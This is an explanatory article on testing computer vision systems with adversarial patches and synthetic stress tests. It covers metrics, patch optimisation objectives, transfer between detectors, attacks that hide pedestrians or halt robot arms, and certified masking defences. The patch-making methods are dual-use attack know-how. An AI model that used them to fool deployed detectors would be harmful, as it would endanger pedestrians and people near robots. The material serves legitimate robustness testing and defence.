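# Adversarial Patches and Synthetic Stress Tests for Computer Vision Systems Before Deployment

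## What these tests are and what average accuracy leaves out

Adversarial patches and synthetic stress tests are two ways to test computer vision systems, mostly before release. An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern optimised to make a vision model err when the pattern is in view. It can be a sticker, a poster or a print on a shirt. A synthetic stress test runs the model on images or scenarios rendered, edited or generated by computer, so that the tester can vary chosen conditions such as rain, time of day or scanner type. Both methods make up for a weakness in aggregate accuracy, the usual measure of a vision model. Aggregate accuracy is the share of correct outputs over a whole test set, so it can stay high while the model fails badly in conditions that the test set contains rarely or never.

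### Classifiers, detectors and their scores

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values, scores each category it covers, and returns the category with the highest score. An object detector takes the same input and returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence between 0 and 1. Developers set a confidence threshold and discard the boxes below it. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more of the pedestrians who are there (higher recall) but usually also reports more who are not (lower precision). Average precision combines results across thresholds. An evaluator moves the threshold from high to low, counts a box as correct if it overlaps enough with the box a human drew, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. Mean average precision is this figure averaged over categories. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object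 Detection* (2026) tabulates earlier attacks, including a 2018 patch of 40 by 40 pixels that cut a detector's mean average precision on a standard photo collection from 65.70% to 0.00%. A system in use has one threshold, however, and the effect of a patch depends on where it is set. If a patch lowers the confidence for a person from 0.9 to 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 removes the person from the output, while a threshold of 0.4 keeps them in it.

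### Adversarial examples, patches and threat models

Adversarial patches grew out of work on subtler changes to images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a human. In the best-known case, adding faint noise to a photograph changes a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

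*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that uses a conspicuous printed sticker. The classifier VGG16 identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but when the researchers placed the sticker beside it, VGG16 classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. They argued that the attack could work even though the sticker is easy to see, because many models run without a person checking each input, and an onlooker may mistake the sticker for art. They also optimised the pattern over many backgrounds and positions, so an attacker does not need to know the scene in advance.

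Testers report the result as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error. The rate means little unless they also state what counts as a trial, such as one video frame or one full drive past a sign. A patch that hides a stop sign in 80% of frames may succeed in far fewer than 80% of drives, because a car that detects the sign in the remaining frames may still stop.

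The figure also depends on what the tester knew and could do. A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by these attributes. In a white-box test, the tester can see inside the model and compute how to change each pixel of the patch to push the output furthest towards the error. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's outputs, which are confidence scores if the system reveals them and otherwise just the final label. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and gives worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks.

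Developers who test their own model before release already have white-box access, so they can look for the worst case directly. Whether an outsider could do as well depends partly on transfer, which is how well a patch made on one model works against another. An attacker who has no access to the target can train a substitute model, make a patch that fools it, and use that patch on the target. Brown and colleagues tried their sticker on a phone app they had not designed it for and found some transfer, but only when the patch filled a large part of the image.

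Models also fail without an attacker. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use, such as images from a new make of camera, a first winter with snow, or patients of a different age. For driving systems, the reference point is the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system should work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, lists environment, geography, time of day and road features as possible limits. The international standard *Road Vehicles* specifies a taxonomy for describing these limits and treats the domain of a car that can drive itself everywhere as unlimited. A written domain determines which failures count. If a manufacturer has included wet roads at night, a model that cannot handle them fails at its job, even if the test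 set contains few examples of them.

### Two hundred wet roads at night

Suppose a model gets 97% of a test set of 10,000 road images right, but only 60% of the 200 images that show wet roads at night. If its accuracy on those 200 fell to zero, it would lose 120 correct answers, and its overall accuracy would drop by 1.2 points, to 95.8%.

Aggregate accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set. If a group makes up 2% of the test set and its accuracy falls by 60 points, aggregate accuracy falls by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points, and a small gain elsewhere is enough to cancel that. The last row of the table shows a third version of the model that fails completely on wet roads at night and is slightly better on everything else.

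| Version of the model | Wet roads at night (200 images) | All other images (9,800) | Whole test set (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 correct (60%) | 9,580 correct (97.8%) | 9,700 correct (97.0%) |
| Blind on wet nights | 0 correct (0%) | 9,580 correct (97.8%) | 9,580 correct (95.8%) |
| Blind on wet nights, better elsewhere | 0 correct (0%) | 9,700 correct (99.0%) | 9,700 correct (97.0%) |

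Anyone who compares only the right-hand column will conclude that nothing happened between the first version and the third.

The obvious remedy is to report accuracy separately for each group, which takes little extra work once someone has labelled the images by condition. But the groups quickly become too small to give reliable estimates. With 200 images, chance alone can easily shift a measured accuracy of 60% by three or four points, and a group as specific as wet roads at night with a cyclist in the lane may contain perhaps half a dozen. Medical imaging has the same shortage. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* that large, matched and labelled sets of real scans may not exist for rare conditions, new scanners or single hospitals. Conditions missing from the test set don't affect the average, and since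 ordinary test sets contain no adversarial patches, average accuracy cannot reveal a weakness to them.

### Equal scores, different failures

Two models with the same average accuracy aren't necessarily interchangeable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the classic argument for this. It calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Which of these models it returns may depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order in which it receives its training images.

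To test this, they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same code and data, changing only the seed. On the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so they were nearly indistinguishable by the usual criterion. On strongly pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 24 times as large. D'Amour and Heller (2021) add in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a less technical account of the work, that a model's accuracy on one kind of corruption may not predict its accuracy on another well. They found a similar pattern in larger models pretrained on 300 million images.

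A classifier at 20% accuracy is useless whatever its seed, and few people plan to run one on pixelated photographs, so the medical half of the study is more informative. The team trained ten models with different seeds to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. The models diverged more on the new camera than their ordinary test results suggested they would (p = 0.007). This matters in practice because clinics routinely buy new cameras. In a companion experiment on skin conditions, accuracy for patients of particular skin types also varied with the seed, while overall accuracy stayed stable.

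These results are from 2020 models, but the problem persists. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines it in medical imaging papers that claim one model is better than another. An earlier analysis had estimated that 86% of classification papers had a more than 5% probability of making a false claim of this kind, and variation between seeds means that a sound claim needs even more evidence. Averaging over several seeds makes the comparison more stable, but a hospital installs only one trained model. A stress test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, and developers can't safely rely on it after retraining, even with identical code and data.

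### Finding a failure and estimating a failure rate

A tester can ask three different questions about a vision system: how often it makes mistakes on ordinary data, whether a search can find an input it gets wrong, and how its performance changes when one condition changes and the rest stay the same.

A conventional test set measures how well a system handles ordinary data, as far as its images resemble those in use. Adversarial patches are used to search for failures. A successful patch proves that a failure exists under the stated threat model, but the experiment doesn't measure how often drivers or patients will be affected, which depends on how many people print patches. Synthetic scenes are well suited to changing one scene factor (a condition that can vary separately, such as viewpoint, lighting or background) while everything else stays fixed. Stammel and colleagues did this with medical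 scans, changing the apparent scanner type or the patient's recorded sex. An algorithm can also search synthetic scenes for ones that cause errors.

D'Amour and colleagues divide stress tests in a way that partly overlaps with this. Stratified tests break results down by subgroup, shifted tests use data from a different source, and contrastive tests change one feature of an input and compare the outputs.

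For whole autonomous systems, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, distinguish falsification, which looks for any disturbance that makes the system fail, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Falsification results are a poor basis for estimating that probability because the methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024).

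The difference shows up in the numbers as soon as a tester concentrates on hard cases. Take the first model from the table and render 1,000 scenes, half of them wet roads at night. If the rendered scenes are as hard as the real ones, the model will fail on about 200 of the 500 wet nights and about 11 of the other 500, which makes 211 errors, or 21%. Its error rate on the ordinary mix is 3%. The figure of 21% is seven times too high because wet nights make up 50% of the rendered scenes and 2% of the ordinary ones. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure with the ratio of the two shares:

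- each failure on a wet night counts 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04, which gives 200 × 0.04 = 8
- each other failure counts 0.98 / 0.50 = 1.96, which gives 11 × 1.96 ≈ 21.6

Together that is 29.6 errors per 1,000 scenes, or 3.0%, the right answer.

Reweighting the results to match real use requires knowing how often each condition occurs and having rendered scenes that cause the same errors as real ones. Testers often lack both. Nobody knows what share of road signs will carry an adversarial patch next year, so an attack success rate of 90% does not mean a 90% chance of failure in use, and reweighting cannot convert one into the other. If a search finds no successful attack, either the system is robust or the search was weak. NIST warns that this field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones. After a run without failures, testers can put a statistical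 bound on the true failure rate, and that bound depends on how many trials they ran and how they chose them.

### Red teaming and fixed benchmarks

NIST's glossary defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour. For a vision system, the testers have a threat model and a goal, such as making the detector miss a pedestrian at a crossing, and they are free to change their approach. They might start with a printed patch, notice that the detector's confidence drops whenever the pedestrian stands in front of a striped wall, and spend the rest of the week testing striped backgrounds.

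A fixed benchmark, unlike a red team, gives every model the same test. ImageNet-C, from which D'Amour and colleagues took their pixelated images, is a stress test of this kind. It applies a set list of corruptions to the standard ImageNet test photographs, so two models, or one model before and after retraining, can be compared on the same scale. Red-team findings can't be compared this way, because a team that finds twelve failures in one system and five in another may have had better ideas the first time. A red team produces a list of failures, each with the conditions that reproduce it, and developers can add those cases to a benchmark that later versions have to pass.

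Real attackers have used methods that a benchmark made only of optimised patches would not contain, which is another reason for keeping people in the loop. NIST describes an investigation of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without optimising anything. In another case, according to US federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driver's licences past an online face check as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

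## Digital experiments with optimised patches

In a digital experiment, the tester pastes a patch into image files instead of printing it. The tester can run thousands of trials with little effort and keep everything except the patch the same. Most of these experiments build on the method that Brown and colleagues used for their toaster sticker.

### Making the toaster patch

Earlier attacks usually started from one photograph x and looked for a nearly identical image x̂ that the classifier would put in a chosen wrong class ŷ. The attacker maximised log P(ŷ | x̂) while changing no pixel value by more than a small amount ε, and the result was tailored to that photograph. Brown and colleagues let pixels take any value, but only inside a small region, and looked for one pattern that would work on all photographs. They defined a patch application operator A(p, x, l, t), which takes four inputs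 and returns an ordinary image:

- p is the patch, a grid of pixel values and the only input that the optimiser may change
- x is a background photograph
- l is the location of the patch in the photograph
- t is a transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size

The operator applies the transformation t to the patch and then overwrites the pixels of the image x at location l. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) writes the same step as (1 − μ) ⊙ x + μ ⊙ δ, where δ is the transformed patch, μ is a mask that is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Because the formula contains only sums and products, a tester with white-box access can calculate how a small change to any patch pixel would change the classifier's output.

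The finished patch p̂ is the one that maximises an average:

p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class ŷ, here "toaster". X is a set of training photographs, T a distribution of transformations and L a distribution of locations. E is the average over random draws from all three. The program cannot compute E exactly, so it estimates the average by sampling. It draws a photograph, a location and a rotation, pastes in the current patch, and calculates whether to raise or lower each patch pixel's value to make "toaster" more probable. It adjusts all the values slightly and draws again.

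Averaging over photographs, locations and transformations means that the attacker doesn't need to know the background, where the patch will appear in the frame, or its tilt and distance from the camera. A patch trained on only one photograph of a table, for example, could rely on the edge of that table. The general technique is called expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from many angles.

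Because the objective uses the logarithm of the probability, raising the probability of "toaster" from 1% to 10% adds as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. Improving the patch in placements where it still fails therefore increases the objective most. But the average covers only the images (X), transformations (T) and locations (L) that the tester included. The printed sticker works best within 20 degrees of upright.

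### Testing on models that had no part in making the patch

Brown and colleagues compared patches made in three ways, using five ImageNet classifiers (Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19). They optimised the first kind of patch on a single model and tested it on that model. They optimised the second kind on all five models together and averaged its success over the five. They optimised the third kind on four models and tested it on the fifth, which stood in for a black-box target. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster. They tested every patch at a range of sizes, with 400 random test images for each size, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

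All three kinds of patch did far better than the toaster picture. They still worked when constrained to resemble a tie-dye design with a peace sign, so many different patterns can have the effect. An attacker who has white-box access, needs to fool the model on only one image and accepts any wrong label can sometimes succeed by changing a single pixel, but a patch that must produce "toaster" across many images on an unseen model has to be much larger.

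The held-out test is less strict than it sounds because VGG16 and VGG19 have similar architectures, so a patch made on one is more likely to work on the other. The tabletop demonstration with the banana ran on VGG16, one of the five models used to make the sticker, so it was not a black-box test. The phone app did provide a black-box test, but the sticker had a weaker effect on it. The team suggested that this may have been partly because they had not optimised the colours for printing.

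Pintor and colleagues measured transfer on a larger scale. They optimised ten patches, each for a different target class, on three small classifiers, and pasted them into 5,000 test images at random positions and angles. Each patch covered about 5% of the image. They then ran 127 models on the patched images, and the table shows five of these models. Attack success here is the share of images that the model assigned to the patch's target class.

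| Classifier | Relation to the patches | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | used to make them | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | unseen | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on attacked images | unseen | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Model A, trained on far more data | unseen | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |
| Model B, trained on far more data | unseen | 73.5% | 50.7% | 10.4% |

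On the twelve unseen models for which the team gives detailed figures, attack success ranged from 0.3% to 10.6%. These rates alone understate the harm, because most of the errors were not the ones the attacker wanted. GoogLeNet, for example, lost 23 points of accuracy.

Across the 127 models, accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy under random patches well, but it predicted accuracy under optimised patches less well. A developer comparing two models with equal accuracy on clean images could therefore find that they differ more under optimised patches than under random ones.

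### From one label to a list of boxes

A detector selects the boxes it returns from a much longer list of candidates. In many designs, each candidate has class scores and an objectness score, the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. The detector applies a confidence threshold, then removes duplicates, which it identifies by their overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. To hide a person, a patch has to suppress every candidate box that would otherwise survive, rather than change a single label.

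The attacker therefore minimises a score instead of maximising one. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, followed a procedure that Thys and colleagues had published in 2019 for hiding people. They minimised the sum

L = λ_m L_m + λ_s L_s + λ_v L_v

L_m is the highest objectness or class score among all the boxes, so if it falls below the detector's threshold, all the other scores do too. L_s penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, L_v penalises pixel values outside the valid range, and the λ weights set how much each term counts. The optimisation still uses the random rotations, sizes and colour changes of expectation over transformation.

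The smoothness term L_s discourages patterns made of single-pixel noise, which would be lost because cameras and printers blur fine detail. Some attacks add a printability term, which penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Physical measurements are still needed to show how much of a patch's effect survives printing. Both terms restrict the search, but the smoothness term can also strengthen a purely digital attack. When Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, the mean average precision (mAP) of the attacked Faster R-CNN detector rose from 29.3% to 37.8%, so the rougher patch did less damage. On another detector, SSD, removing the term made almost no difference.

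A patch can lower mAP without hiding anyone from the detector. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which the patch splits the box around a pedestrian into fragments, such as one box on the head and another on the legs. None of the fragments overlaps the correct box by the required 50%, so mAP counts a miss and several false alarms, although the fragments would still give a car a reason to brake. The paper proposes a stricter measure, which counts an image as a success for the attacker only if at least one person in it has no box touching them.

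The two measures can rank attacks differently. Against the detector YOLOv3, a patch from an earlier attack called T-SEA cut mAP to 32.2%, while the patch from *DePatch* (2024) cut it only to 55.9%. But at least one person went completely undetected in 39.9% of images with the DePatch patch, compared with 36.2% with the T-SEA patch. The stricter measure is also biased, because in a crowded image the attack succeeds if only one of many people goes undetected.

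### What control patches rule out

A patch can lower a detector's score even if its pattern has not been optimised, because it covers part of the object and adds an unfamiliar texture to the scene. The tester therefore has to paste in a plain or random patch of the same size at the same places before attributing the drop to the optimised pattern. When the patch is meant to produce a particular label, the right control is a picture of the object that label names, as in the toaster experiment, because a classifier that labels a picture of a toaster "toaster" is correct.

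In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) used plain grey squares as a control and counted only losses beyond those the squares caused. The squares alone reduced YOLOv10's average precision for people from 0.59 to 0.52. In the simplest of their four set-ups, optimised patches reduced it by a further 0.10 on average across ordinary and specially hardened versions of the detector. Measured from clean images, the loss would have been 0.17, of which two fifths comes from covering people up.

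A plain grey control patch can also affect detectors. In the 2024 experiments, Bayer and colleagues noticed that all their detectors reacted to one shade of grey, exactly halfway between black and white. They suspect this is because training software commonly uses that grey to fill the gaps between images. Zhu and colleagues tried three controls, and the average mAP over three detectors was 56.3% with random noise, 54.2% with grey and 50.5% with white. Their optimised patch lowered it to 28.3%, so the choice of control doesn't change their conclusion, but it could change the conclusion of an experiment with a smaller effect.

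In many results, the gap between optimised and random patches is smaller. Cao and colleagues optimised a patch against YOLOv2, tested it on other detectors, and also reported figures for random patches. Their percentages give the share of images in which a patch completely hid at least one person from the detector, averaged over eight datasets.

| Detector under test | Random patch | Optimised patch | Difference (points) |
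|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used to make the patch) | 16.4% | 71.3% | 54.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 17.0% | 50.2% | 33.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% | 47.5% | 24.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 13.6 |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2% | 31.2% | 13.0 |

The optimised patches' reported success rate of 36% against YOLOv5 is about 14 percentage points higher than that of random patches. In most of the images where YOLOv5 missed a person, it would probably have done so with a random patch too.

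*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested object detectors against patches originally made for classifiers. It reports that the patches alone lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP only from 36.9% to 33.6%, while patches and image noise together lowered it to 20.9%. But the comparison doesn't include noise alone, so the extra loss may have little to do with the patches.

In a well-controlled experiment, a successful patch shows that the model's output can depend heavily, across many scenes, on a small region that contains no real evidence for that output, but it is harder to establish why.

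### Why patches work

Brown and colleagues said they believed the patch works through salience. On their account, an ImageNet classifier has to return one label even when a photograph contains several objects, so it learns in training to pick out the most salient one. The optimiser then produces a pattern more salient to the network than any real object. The toaster control fits this account, since a picture of an ordinary toaster has no such advantage over a real banana and usually fails to change the label. But the control doesn't test the account, because the only measure of the patch's salience is its success in changing the label. The account also can't cover detectors, which may report as many objects as they find. The team expected a detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster and still detect the other objects in the scene. Patches that hide people were optimised for a different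 goal, so they don't refute this expectation, but they need another explanation.

According to Pintor and colleagues, a patch creates a spurious link to the target class and makes the image unlike any natural one. Their figures offer some support for this. GoogLeNet ranked the target class first in only 9.0% of images but in the top five in 32.6%, so the pattern carried evidence for the target even when the target didn't rank first. On the three models trained to resist attacks, the target almost never ranked first, yet accuracy still fell by 13 to 16 points. Patches evidently also make it harder for models to recognise what was already in the picture, though some of the lost accuracy must come from the patch covering part of it.

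Other evidence suggests that patches exploit features particular to a family of networks. In 2024, Bayer and colleagues made 280 patches using 28 detectors, ran them through a separate classifier and plotted them by similarity. Patches from the same family formed clusters, and those furthest from the centre of the plot transferred worst. The clustering is more reliable than the link between distance and transfer, because t-SNE, the plotting method, keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances.

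*AdvSerial* (2026) also attributes its transfer results to biases specific to each detector family. A patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time on YOLOv2, but patches made on YOLO detectors succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. *DePatch* suggests a simpler reason for that gap. R-CNN detectors propose far more candidate boxes, so a patch has more to suppress. Because ready-made detectors differ in architecture, training objective and number of boxes at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters. A proper test would require training detectors that differ in only one respect.

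Patches can transfer between detector families, so at least part of their effect must be common to those families. Zhu and colleagues optimised a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on SSD, which they had left out of the optimisation. The patch cut SSD's mAP to 32.1%, compared with 56.9% for a grey square. Cao and colleagues guess from the fragmented bounding boxes that their patch may resemble a human head to the network.

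### Larger and newer models

Models A and B in the classifier table were both trained on far more data, but Model A lost only six points of accuracy, while Model B lost as many as GoogLeNet. These are older models, and the patches came from three small networks. The test measures how well some large models resist patches made for other networks, so it doesn't show how they would perform against patches made for them.

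Larger and newer detectors seem to resist transferred patches slightly better. In the 2024 experiments by Bayer and colleagues, the large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the most resistant to patches from other families. They were also the best models for making patches, so attackers benefit from better detectors too. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports a similar ranking for patterned camouflage. The YOLO detectors it tested lost a mean of 37% of their average precision compared with unoptimised reference patterns. YOLOv9e, a large model, lost 18%, and YOLOv12n, a newer but very small one, lost 27%.

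Cao and colleagues found no such improvement. Their YOLOv2 patch hid at least one person from YOLOv8 in 37.8% of images and from YOLO11 in 45.1%, higher rates than for the older YOLOv4 and YOLOv5. They compared the patch with random patches only on the older detectors, so it isn't clear how much of the effect on the newer ones came from the pattern itself.

Attack methods have also changed. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), patches made on YOLOv2 failed completely on two R-CNN-type detectors and succeeded 10.5% to 13.8% of the time on YOLOv3. Five years later, Cao's patch, also made on YOLOv2, beat the random control by 24 points on Faster R-CNN. The two studies used different measures, but a low transfer rate from 2020 is no longer a reason for confidence.

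Results on transformer-based detectors are mixed. Patches made on one such detector, RT-DETR, were among the least transferable in the 2024 experiments. In *AdvSerial*, patches made on another, D-DETR, succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO models, while patches made on YOLO models succeeded 16% to 62% of the time on D-DETR. Using a transformer evidently does not prevent patch attacks, and results depend a good deal on which transformer the tester picks.

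White-box access doesn't guarantee the strongest attack either. Bayer and colleagues did more damage to YOLO-NAS with patches made on models from almost every other family than with patches made on YOLO-NAS itself. A developer who tested the model only with its own patches would have thought it safer than it was. When Bayer and colleagues attacked YOLOv10 directly in 2026, repeated training against patches restored only part of its performance. Each patch took them about three and a half hours to make on one graphics card, which is manageable for a developer but adds up when a test needs hundreds.

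### Patches against robot control models

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and output the movements of a robot arm. Many build on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. In experiments on these models, success means completing a whole task, during which the robot takes many images and may recover from an early mistake. Even so, the experiments so far have not shown that a patch does less harm here than it does to a model's output on a single photograph.

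The strongest result assumes full white-box access. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the robot failed in 100% of trials with its optimised patch in view, 39.5% with an unoptimised patch, and 23.5% with no patch. Optimising the pattern therefore accounts for about 60 percentage points. A demonstration on a real arm adds a more direct control. The arm stopped when the experimenters put the printed patch into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back, so an unrelated fault is an unlikely explanation.

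The effect remains large when attackers have less access to the target model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested a patch made on OpenVLA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, against a fine-tuned relative. Average task success fell from 98.25% to 5.75% in the simulated setting and to 40.25% in what the paper calls its physical setting. Patches made with earlier objectives left the simulated success rate between 41% and 69%, so a tester who used only those patches would have judged the model moderately robust. Transferring a patch to a close relative is easier than transferring it to an unrelated product.

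Grey-box access lies between these two. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as knowing a model's structure and being able to query it without seeing its parameters. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) uses the term for partial access to a model's internal signals plus a short opening part of the robot's run. In tests on a real robot, with 50 trials per condition, the attack cut the robot's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The method doesn't cover robots whose internals are fully hidden. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), mainly a study of defences, a printed patch cut the average success rate of undefended robots from 68.0% to 20.3%, with 100 trials per task and condition.

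Using several cameras gives only limited protection against adversarial objects. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested one such object on two control models that combine three camera views. Task success fell by 14% to 19% when only one camera saw the object and by 31% to 40% when all three did. The wrist cameras were more vulnerable, probably because the robot relies on them most when it grasps.

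Failed tasks show that a patch disrupts a robot, but not that the attacker controls what the robot does. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) points out that overall task failure doesn't establish that a patch acts on a chosen object. To show that, a tester would have to put several objects on the table and check that the robot mishandles the targeted one but still picks up the others. These failure rates also don't carry over to a vision-language model that only answers questions about photographs. Such a model has no physical task to fail, so a tester would first have to decide which wrong answers count as a success for the attacker.

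## Proofs of patch robustness and tests of defences

A failed attack shows only that one patch didn't work. A developer needs to know the model's worst-case accuracy, which is the share of test images it gets right whatever patch an attacker uses within a stated threat model. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on this figure, because another patch may succeed on images where the tested one failed. A proof gives a lower bound, called certified accuracy, which is the share of test images on which it shows that no patch of a stated kind and size can succeed.

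certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy can be far lower than accuracy under attack. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 60.0% and an accuracy under attack of 85.7% for a defended road-sign classifier facing patches that cover 2.4% of the image. The classifier's worst-case accuracy could therefore be anywhere between those two figures.

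### Two rounds of masking

That classifier uses PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a defence designed to work with any image classifier. PatchCleanser blanks out parts of the image to hide the patch. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks (blank blocks) such that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate PatchCleanser's masks on a line of six pixels with a patch two pixels wide. Five masks, each two pixels wide, are enough to cover every position of the patch. PatchCleanser first runs the classifier once with each mask and returns the label if all five runs agree. If they don't, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and runs the classifier again with that mask and each of the five masks in turn. If all these second-round runs give the same label as the first mask did alone,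 it returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

| Pixels the first mask hides | Patch pixels still visible | First-round label | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5 and 6 | cat | not needed (majority label) |
| 2–3 | 5 and 6 | cat | not needed (majority label) |
| 3–4 | 5 and 6 | cat | not needed (majority label) |
| 4–5 | 6 | fox | adding mask 5–6 gives "dog", so "fox" fails |
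| 5–6 | none | dog | all five second masks give "dog", so PatchCleanser returns it |

The attacker controls four of the five first-round labels and still loses. The guarantee holds for any image that meets a condition called two-mask correctness:

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and m₁ in the mask set

Here F is the classifier, x the clean image, y its correct label, and ⊙ m means blanking the pixels under mask m. The two masks may be identical, so the condition also covers single masks.

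The proof covers the three ways in which PatchCleanser can return a label. If all first-round masks give the same label, that label is correct, because one of the masks hides the patch and so gives the correct label. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct label instead. If the majority label is wrong, the first-round mask that hides the patch gives the correct label as a minority label, and every second mask gives the same label, so PatchCleanser returns it instead of the majority label.

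Testers can check the condition without an attack by running the classifier on a clean, labelled image with every pair of masks, which makes 666 combinations for the usual 36 masks. If any prediction is wrong, the image doesn't count towards certified accuracy, although PatchCleanser might still classify it correctly under every possible patch.

Using fewer masks saves computing time, but the masks then have to be larger. For a patch of width p and masks placed s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. On the six-pixel line, three masks hiding pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6 would be enough. But the first and last together hide the whole line, so a classifier could name the dog only by luck. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide and 36 masks, the formula gives masks of 64 by 64 pixels, and two of them hide at most 16% of the image.

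### Certified accuracy, cost and coverage

Xiang and colleagues obtained their best ImageNet results with a vision transformer, which had 84.8% accuracy without the defence. With the defence set up for a square patch covering 2% of the image, the model had 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy. The best earlier defence had 26.0% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy was 66.4% for a 1% patch and 59.0% for a 3% patch, and it fell to 20.5% for a patch half as wide as the image. With 36 masks, the defence took 672 milliseconds per image. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but reduced certified accuracy to 44.3%.

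In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim the highest later figure, 75.5% for a 2% patch with a single round of masking. They also quote 64.9% for a 2023 method that improves the classifier's training for PatchCleanser. The 75.5% figure should be treated with caution because their proofs show that enough masks cover every patch position, but not that the voting rule then picks the correct label. The rule returns a label that appears exactly k times, where k is the number of masks that cover each patch position. An attacker who controls the masked images where the patch is still visible could make a wrong label appear k times too. PatchCleanser has a second round of masking to settle such disagreements.

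Other recent work has traded certified accuracy against different goals. *PatchCURE* (2023), the successor to *PatchCleanser*, lets developers balance certified accuracy, clean accuracy and the amount of computation needed. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that *PatchCURE* certified 53.4% of ImageNet images against a patch 32 pixels wide, while *MRCert*'s own method certified 39.5%.

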